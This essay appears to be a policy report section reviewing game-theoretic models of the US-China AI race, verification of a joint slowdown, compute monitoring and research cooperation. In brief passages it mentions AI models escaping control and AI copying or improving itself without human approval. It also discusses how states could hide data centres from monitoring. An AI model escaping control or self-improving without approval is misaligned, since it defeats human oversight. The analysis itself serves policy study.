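A leader with a gap of 0.1 could lose the race by being more careful. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.1 if it let the leader win.

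Reducing enmity can raise the leader's safety level as much as widening the gap does. If the gap stays at 0.1 but enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the safety level rises to 0.5, the same as if the gap had quadrupled and enmity had stayed at 0.8.

The gap has no natural unit, but it can be roughly converted into months because complete precautions set a developer back by exactly 1 on the same scale. If complete precautions would delay a project by a year, a seven-month lead is a gap of 0.58, and at the highest enmity the leader would run a 42% risk of disaster. If they would take three years, the same lead is a gap of only 0.19 and the risk is 81%. How safe a seven-month lead is therefore depends on how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows.

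The formula depends on how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival, whichever country that rival is in. For a leading American developer, the nearest rival is usually another American company. In this model, then, a wider lead over China would make American companies more careful only if something already bound them to act as one team.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study how to lower enmity. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner must give half to causes that every developer values as highly as its own profits, enmity of 0.8 has the effect of 0.4. A leader with a gap of 0.1 then doubles its safety level to 0.25. But a winner with that much money and power may be able to break its promise. Companies can at least sue each other, but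 two states would again face Fearon's commitment problem.

### What rivals know about each other

The formula assumes that the leader can see how capable the second team is. American and Chinese developers can't fully do that, because they may keep their best models private. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even its own.

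When teams can't see each other's capabilities, each team's caution depends on its own strength. A strong team takes precautions because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team takes more risks. A disaster is then likely only if every team is weak, since otherwise a stronger, more careful team wins. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will take risks if they are closely matched.

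The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 1. The range is the highest capability a team can have, so at a range of 8, skill matters much more than skipping precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, range 2 | 5 teams, range 2 | 2 teams, range 8 | 5 teams, range 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

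At this level of enmity, knowing more never makes the race safer. At lower enmity it sometimes does, if skill also matters little.

When capabilities are public, adding teams always makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the best two. That gap averages a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five. When capabilities are hidden and their range is wide, however, five teams are slightly safer than two because a weak team is less likely to come first. This exception underlies Jeffrey Ding's doubts about a large American lead.

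In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted it to two states and added luck. If one state is ahead by d after subtracting the cost of its precautions, then

its chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. When d is 0.2, the leading state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

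Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chances of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy helps. When states learn each other's capabilities, those far apart compete less, but those close together cut more corners. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer on balance if decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that.

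This weakens the claim that close races always make competitors reckless. Two evenly matched states may not be tempted to cut corners if luck will largely decide who wins. But if automated AI research can turn a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one, the race is highly decisive, and the original model is a better guide.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending grew, and in 1945 the Americans went ahead with the first test although some of their physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the theory, but the United States entered the war between 1940 and 1942, and that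 explains much of the change more simply.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four more historical cases, one for each combination of gap and secrecy.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden capabilities | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public capabilities | The space race: high risk | The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

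One case of each kind can illustrate a theory but not test it, and some of these cases fit poorly. South Africa's rivals didn't know how far its program had got, so they were hardly racing it. The missile race is more instructive, because the United States rushed in the belief that it was behind when it was actually ahead. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. American officials who suspect China of hiding a stronger model could make the same mistake, whatever the published measures of the gap show.

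Two of their other results bear on the United States and China. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both states become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. That assumption probably fits AI better, since a follower's model can also escape control or help an attacker. If so, a large lead protects the world less than the original model suggests. The second result is that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. This depends on their assumption that autocracies mind disasters less, which they base on research about casualties in war.

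### Followers just behind the leader

A follower that is close behind but not level may be the most dangerous competitor. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and must decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a narrowing gap adds danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing this work, report that a larger gap means more risk when the states are very hostile. A capable follower that badly wants to win may gamble because it can't win any other way, and it has less need to gamble once it has caught up.

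A country that is a few months behind a rival it deeply distrusts could easily be in that position. If China is in that position, measures that keep it slightly behind might make it more reckless, and only a much larger gap would discourage it. Nobody has measured where the United States and China fall on these scales, so the model is more useful for ruling out a simple rule than for supporting a particular policy.

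Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in a simulated race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, while a single round paid at most 2.4.

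A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose the whole payoff. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of ten had a 54% chance of losing the payoff.

The researchers preregistered predictions that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing early results, the researchers added a version with a maximum risk of 10%. Choices in that version differed significantly from those in the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, Unsafe choices were more common at the two larger risks, while the regressions and the discussion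 indicate the opposite.

In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% to 70% of the time. This is the experiment's strongest result, but the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

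The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When the player's own last move had been Unsafe, the estimated effect of being further behind was small and in the opposite direction.

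The experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because every player had exactly one rival, with nobody developing alone for comparison. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides. The Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, helped fund the work. For states, the experiment is mainly useful as modest evidence that visible corner-cutting spreads. A government that sees its rival release a model without testing may conclude that it can do without its own tests.

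### Whether more competitors make a race worse

If only the nearest rival matters, newcomers far behind the frontier, such as India's developers, have almost no effect on how careful the leader is. Whether a closer race reduces care is a more important question for developers near the front, and the models conflict on it.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two can be the worst number of competitors to have. In this model, every developer ends up with a product, and any of the products can cause the catastrophe. A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival therefore weakens its own product without making anyone safer. All the developers end up equally careless, at a level set by the one that most wants to win.

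Extra competitors reduce the incentive to be reckless because a slightly stronger product is then less likely to decide who wins. Among N equal rivals, the benefit of a little more recklessness is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two rivals and 0.16 for five. Two is clearly the worst number for safety only if developers value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe.

A year later, the same economist co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. The paper assumes that the whole industry has a fixed pool of resources and that each firm divides its share between speed and safety. If more firms divide the same pool, more of it goes to speed, and the danger rises.

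When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect success to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain how the head of a company can sincerely warn about AI and still build it as fast as possible.

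In the model, extra resources always bring powerful AI sooner. They also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can do more safety work, but more dangerous if there are more firms than that. A shortage of chips might therefore reduce safety in a race between two or three developers. However, the model assumes that every firm's resources change together, while American export controls limit only one side's chips.

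The two models differ mainly in what happens when a competitor joins. Companies in the same country bid for the same chips and staff, so it is reasonable to assume they share a fixed pool of resources, and splitting the American effort among more companies probably adds risk. That assumption fits countries badly, because a new South Korean project doesn't take an equal share of American or Chinese compute. The evidence doesn't show how a third or fourth serious competitor among states would affect risk.

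### Racing when nobody is ahead

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much competition speeds up three equal American companies. They cover the same stretch of progress as in Gan's earlier scenario, which ends with AI that surpasses human scientists, and each chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. In the model, the companies take 18 months when they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

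The difference arises because a single company requires a much larger reduction in danger to accept a month of delay than the three companies would as a group. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period and calls the total the cumulative hazard. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, while a cut of 0.0025 would be enough for the group. Of the gap between these figures, 0.005 exists because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. Nearly all the rest, 0.075, exists because a company that delays alone loses some of its chance of commercial leadership.

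More companies make the race faster:

| Companies | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures apply if each new company brings its own compute but the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as the number of companies grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five companies.

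Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set competition just strong enough for the three companies to race at that speed. Only the figures for the common rule and for other numbers of companies are results. If the starting risk were 25%, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8%. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

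In the model, spending more on safety also doesn't offset the risk from racing. If all three companies had to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, they would also raise research's share from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from customers. The risk would fall to about 54%, still far above the 6% under a common rule. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

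Restraint by one company helps somewhat. If a company slowed to the level of the common rule, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk would fall to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible promise to slow down leads rivals to slow down. Both results are evidence against the fear that rivals would speed up to exploit a company's restraint, though in Gan's model their response depends on how valuable the prize is.

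The most surprising result is that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead by spending more on research, because its rivals would have the results the same day. Each company's research would also make the frontier they all share more dangerous, so each would weigh the full danger against its own impatience.

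Real publication is slower and less complete. A company that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and one that holds back its best work has a reason to race again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would receive the published findings too. If the American companies published everything and Chinese developers kept their own advances private, openness would end the race among the American companies but help China in the race between countries. Openness between countries could work only if both published, and neither could easily check whether the other had held something back.

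### Which claims about close races hold up

A small gap is dangerous when a little extra speed could win a large prize, and much less dangerous when it couldn't. This explains why two level teams take no precautions at all in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, while Gan's open companies, which are also exactly level, are very careful. When Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates, the three racing companies take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

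This claim has the best support, but the support is mostly theoretical. The theoretical models include an assumption that precautions reduce a developer's speed or competitive strength, so developers in them necessarily have some temptation to skip precautions. If safety work also makes AI systems more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, the temptation is weaker than in these models.

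A smaller gap doesn't always make developers less careful. Exceptions can arise when luck matters, when capabilities are hidden, or when a hostile follower is close enough to gamble on overtaking the leader. Every additional competitor plausibly makes things worse among American companies, but whether the same is true among countries is unsettled.

Companies' behavior is a rough check at best. Few leading Chinese developers publish safety test results, which is consistent with followers cutting corners, but their different laws and customers could also explain it. Anthropic delayed training its next model even though American rivals were close, which the simplest model of a race would not predict. A better test would compare how long one company tested its models when its nearest rival was weeks behind versus months behind.

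## Whether rivals could keep to a joint slowdown

Developers that cut corners in a race might all agree to slow down, but each would have to trust the others to keep to the agreement. Pessimists expect such an agreement to fail whatever the size of the capability gap, because cheating would be tempting and hard to detect.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that a pause would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, and that each would need to confirm that the others had stopped. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations article, lists the obstacles Anthropic named. Earlier systems for checking arms agreements took decades to build. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment. Inspectors would have to cover every serious developer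 in the world and would need help from the chipmakers. A developer that continued in secret could also take the lead.

Goldstein adds China to the obstacles Anthropic listed. He thinks Beijing is interested in safeguards mostly as a way to reduce the American advantage. He gives no evidence for this, and Beijing's motive may not matter much, because a government can keep to an agreement it signed for selfish reasons if it wouldn't benefit from cheating.

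### Inspections that reveal too much

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could in principle save money by agreeing to keep their arsenals as they are. They rarely do, and the reason seems to be that each fears the other will cheat. A country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries often refuse because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

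Inspectors must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned. Suppose inspectors need access to 60 of a country's 100 military sites to deter cheating. A deal is possible if the country can safely open 70, but not if it can safely open only 40. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing of military value, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected country can open up further.

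Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the disputes were over access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the agency that both guarded him and hid weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

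Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, which inspectors would have had to verify. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Negotiators sometimes found ways to check compliance without exposing military secrets. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was banned, without revealing how the permitted missiles worked.

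AI falls between these cases. Private companies own most data centers, so a visit should reveal less than a tour of a military base. But the chips inside hold a company's best models and training code, and an inspector who copied those could close the capability gap in a day. A list of data centers would also help a saboteur. Like the civilian aircraft of the 1930s, the chips that serve customers can quickly be switched to forbidden work. An agreement would need an equivalent of the missile sensor that could show what the chips were doing without exposing the model.

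### Two developers and a safety threshold

Rivals may sometimes slow down without a treaty. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that care only about profit. At every moment, each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing).

A safety threshold represents the level of ability that researchers know how to handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could strike at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. The danger rises or stays the same as the leader gets further above the threshold. Pacing here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

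A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises, with α larger than β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold as unattractive as the real, changing rate makes it.

| Effective hazard | Which outcomes can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
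| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The cutoffs come from what a company gives up by slowing down. If both companies pace instead of racing, each loses some growth from its own progress but suffers less damage from its rival's progress, so the net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than that, both prefer to race. A leader that slows down alone loses more, (1 − g)α, because its rival advances regardless, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is larger still.

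In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so either outcome can last. The leader starts on the threshold with the follower 0.1 behind. If the leader paces and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table shows the leader's expected profits, calculated with the paper's formulas, as a multiple of its present profit rate.

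| What the companies do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader waits, then both pace | 0.370 |
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader waits, then both race | 0.340 |

Waiting is the leader's best choice if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up, but a mistake if it expects the follower to keep racing. Once they are level, both would do better if both slowed down, but neither can make that happen alone. The last column of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs has the same structure. In this range, the companies need a reason to believe each other more than they need different incentives.

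Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose at three quarters of racing speed, pacing would be nearly as fast as racing, so the companies would give up little by choosing it. The cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out a lasting race.

### Why the leader waits

In the pacing outcome, the leader waits while the follower races until it has caught up with the leader. The follower has no reason to slow down sooner, because that would lengthen the leader's wait and tempt it to stop waiting. The leader gives up its entire lead to get the slowdown because a disaster would ruin it too, and because the follower will stop racing only once they are equal.

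In this model, a joint slowdown is easier to start when the gap is small, because a leader with a larger lead is less willing to wait. By the paper's formulas, the leader in the example does better by waiting at once than by racing forever only if the follower is less than about 0.29 behind. A leader further ahead would race on, at least for a while. A leader whose models were already far above the safety threshold would also race on, because the wait would be long and dangerous.

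This is a problem for Amodei's proposal that the United States slow down and keep its lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a deal. Fudenberg and Koh's follower behaves much as Salib expects China to. But a slowdown that eliminates the US lead is unlikely to win over American officials who already reject one because it might shrink that lead.

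### Hidden models

The analysis so far assumes that each company can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each sees only its rival's released models, which lag behind the rival's internal ones by a fixed time. A company that agreed to slow down can then race in secret for the length of that lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the rival can no longer catch up.

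If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers stay the same, restraint survives a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a longer delay, each company does better by cheating, even though it knows a race will follow. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, restraint can survive any delay, because neither company wants to race.

These units don't convert into months, but such delays do occur. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview more than three months before the public got a comparable model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator follow unreleased models from inside the company, much as METR did at Anthropic.

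### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh model rival firms and say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments presumably care about deaths as well as lost profits, which should make them more willing to slow down. But they also fear domination by a rival, which the model doesn't capture because no lead in it is large enough to settle the contest. The model also gives both sides the same top speed, although the United States has several times as much compute as China.

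If β rises to 1.9 in the example, each side minds the other's progress almost as much as it values its own. The lower cutoff then falls to 0.05, while the upper one stays at 1.0. Pacing would be possible even if the danger were slight, but racing would also remain possible until the danger was severe. This suggests that hostility alone would not rule out a slowdown, though the outcome would depend heavily on what each side expected of the other.

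### How long an agreement could last

Gan models two governments that sign an agreement and pay for inspectors. Both stop improving their AI and continue their safety research, so the capability gap stays the same. Each can still cheat by advancing in secret.

| Outcome for one country | Assumed payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
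| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs depend on further assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and full control of the outcome is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one of them cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 2.5 to each country, which is 90% of 3 (1 for surviving plus 2 for half the control) minus 0.2. Gan says no evidence guides the values of 1 and 4.

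If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its program and both race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is. It loses on average if inspectors would catch at least 32% of attempts within the response window. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. If the window is shorter than about 6.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

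In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader initially has 12 months to respond. That window shrinks as compute grows during the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of monitoring to each country | What the agreement is still worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
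| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

With the value of a race set at 1.0, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If the leader takes one month to restart its program, cooperation ends at month 14.8. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If the follower also has to match the leader's safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

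The extra months matter because a short agreement achieves little that the leader couldn't do alone. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. The leader can't pause alone for longer without losing its lead, but a joint pause of 36 months would cut the risk to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's program. If it doesn't, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

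### What a larger lead does to an agreement

In Gan's model, a lead helps because it gives the leader time to respond. A follower that starts six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. No agreement with such a follower can begin at the assumed cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

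For followers that learn nothing from the leader, Gan also calculates how far behind they must be for an agreement to start.

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Lag needed |
|---|---|
| The same | 11.6 months |
| Half | 7.3 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months |

However, a lead may give the follower less reason to cooperate. In Gan's main example, the two countries would share control equally after a race. If the leader would get 55% instead, the follower gains less from a pause and more from cheating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends before month 3. Whether a larger lead helps on balance depends on the example's numbers, which are invented.

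Gan's pause also preserves the gap, and Salib says China will refuse such an arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing removes the gap, so the leader has to give up its lead. In a real negotiation, the rivals would have to settle whether the leader keeps its lead before they discussed inspectors.

There are good reasons not to read month 18.9 as a forecast. Gan counts a country as having lost its position as soon as its rival overtakes it during the pause. But in the main scenario, even a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would finish behind the leader. The leader would restart on schedule and reach the last stage of AI development at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

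Greater danger can also weaken the agreement. With the scenario's risks of disaster, about 80% for a race and 2% for a long pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race it would probably not survive. The follower would know this and could cheat without fear of a restart. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes believable after about six months, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that more danger favors restraint, because in their model a company's own fear of disaster can be enough to hold it back.

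The cost of monitoring in Gan's game covers only resources and leaves out the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring can expose secrets. If including it raised the cost by about three quarters, no agreement could start.

The shrinking window is a more robust result. It appears in every version of the game that gives an agreement any time to work, and it happens because compute keeps growing. An agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking, so much depends on whether inspectors can count chips.

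### How inspectors could check compute

Reliable checks would help with more than a pause. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say that such checks could let the two countries cooperate more widely, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide chip monitoring into three jobs: tracking new chips, watching the chips at known sites and finding hidden ones. New chips are the easiest to track, because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today.

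Chips that have already left the factory are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. These are likely to include smuggled chips.

Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment, but small ones look like ordinary buildings. The table gives sizes in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent.

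| Size of site | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant far too large for the building |
| 1,000 chips | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 chips | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with nothing unusual about it |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but no one was trying to hide those data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a country making a serious effort could perhaps hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

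Even sites too small for satellites to detect reliably could undermine a joint slowdown. The chips that trained South Korea's Motif 3 drew less than 2 megawatts, under a fifth of the smallest load that satellites reliably detect. Motif 3 trailed the most advanced models, so it doesn't show that a hidden site could overtake a leading developer that had paused. But research keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If that requirement falls by 70% a year, as training costs did between 2020 and 2022, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 30,000 in a year and 9,000 in two.

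At the sites they know about, inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing without learning how the models work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how they might do this. A developer declares each job its chips have run. Inspectors repeat some of these jobs on a separate, secure set of chips and check that the results match. They then compare the total declared computing with the data center's electricity use. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of the computing that the power readings imply, the developer has to explain the rest. Inspectors could also use security features built into the chips and devices that monitor the traffic between them.

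*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes continuous monitoring of chips at declared sites. It also suggests limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that the chips could still serve customers but couldn't train large models. Continuous monitoring has a precedent in the round-the-clock surveillance that nuclear inspectors already use.

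Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually have six largely independent ways to check on one another, but many of the devices this would require don't exist yet or have never been tested against someone determined to fool them. Governments can already use whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. How well these work depends on how many people know about a secret program and how loyal those people are.

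*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that an agreement controlling only compute would let AI keep improving through better data and algorithms. The draft treaty therefore restricts some research as well. Those restrictions would be harder to verify than limits on chips, which inspectors can count, because a better training method may be known only to a few researchers.

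Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what either would do if it found a violation. Gan's figures suggest that catching about a third of attempts in time could be enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would have about a two in three chance of succeeding, which few defense ministries would accept. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and deliberate attempts to defeat the checks. Either government could start by hiding a few thousand chips in its own country and timing how long its inspectors take to find them.

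## What American and Chinese researchers and governments have done together

Cooperation on AI between the United States and China has been modest, and it differs a great deal among researchers, companies and governments. The two countries have never made an AI agreement that would need inspectors.

### Joint papers and joint warnings

Researchers were already working together when the United States was far ahead. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. It still held that position in 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. In late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

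These figures don't show that the American lead encouraged joint work. China had many more AI researchers in 2022 than a decade earlier, which could by itself explain the change, and most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

Partnerships can also spread capability. Microsoft opened a research lab in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. A government trying to protect a lead has reason to scrutinize such arrangements.

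Senior scientists have issued joint warnings through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings that began in England in October 2023. The conveners include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they recommended research on verification, and they met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

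The participants speak only for themselves, and American companies have not visibly changed their plans in response. IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028, which would bring their companies close to the red line on self-improvement.

The Singapore Consensus, from May 2025, is more practical. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore in April to list the safety problems most worth studying. The list covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control systems after release. The researchers argued that rivals can share safety work that gives nobody much of an advantage, just as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for the same customers. But the list doesn't commit anyone to work on these problems.

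### Which safety topics rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues examined four risks of joint safety research. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than the country sharing the work, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. They consider verification and shared protocols safer areas for cooperation than infrastructure and testing, though some projects in the first two areas are risky and some in the other two are fairly safe.

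| Area | Safer to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much compute a training run used | Devices whose design requires details of a country's chips |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed rules for national security uses |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | A shared computing cluster |
| Testing | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks |

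Safety testing is sensitive partly because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A rival that learns such a technique from a safety test can use it to make its own models more capable.

One risk of verification research is that a country that helps design a monitoring device could hide a flaw in it, then use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

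Their ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Some of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the International Dialogues and so has an interest in finding topics that rivals can safely discuss. The paper also does not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. A shared definition of an AI incident is safe to negotiate, but it would prevent few accidents unless governments used it to warn each other.

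### Companies' separate promises

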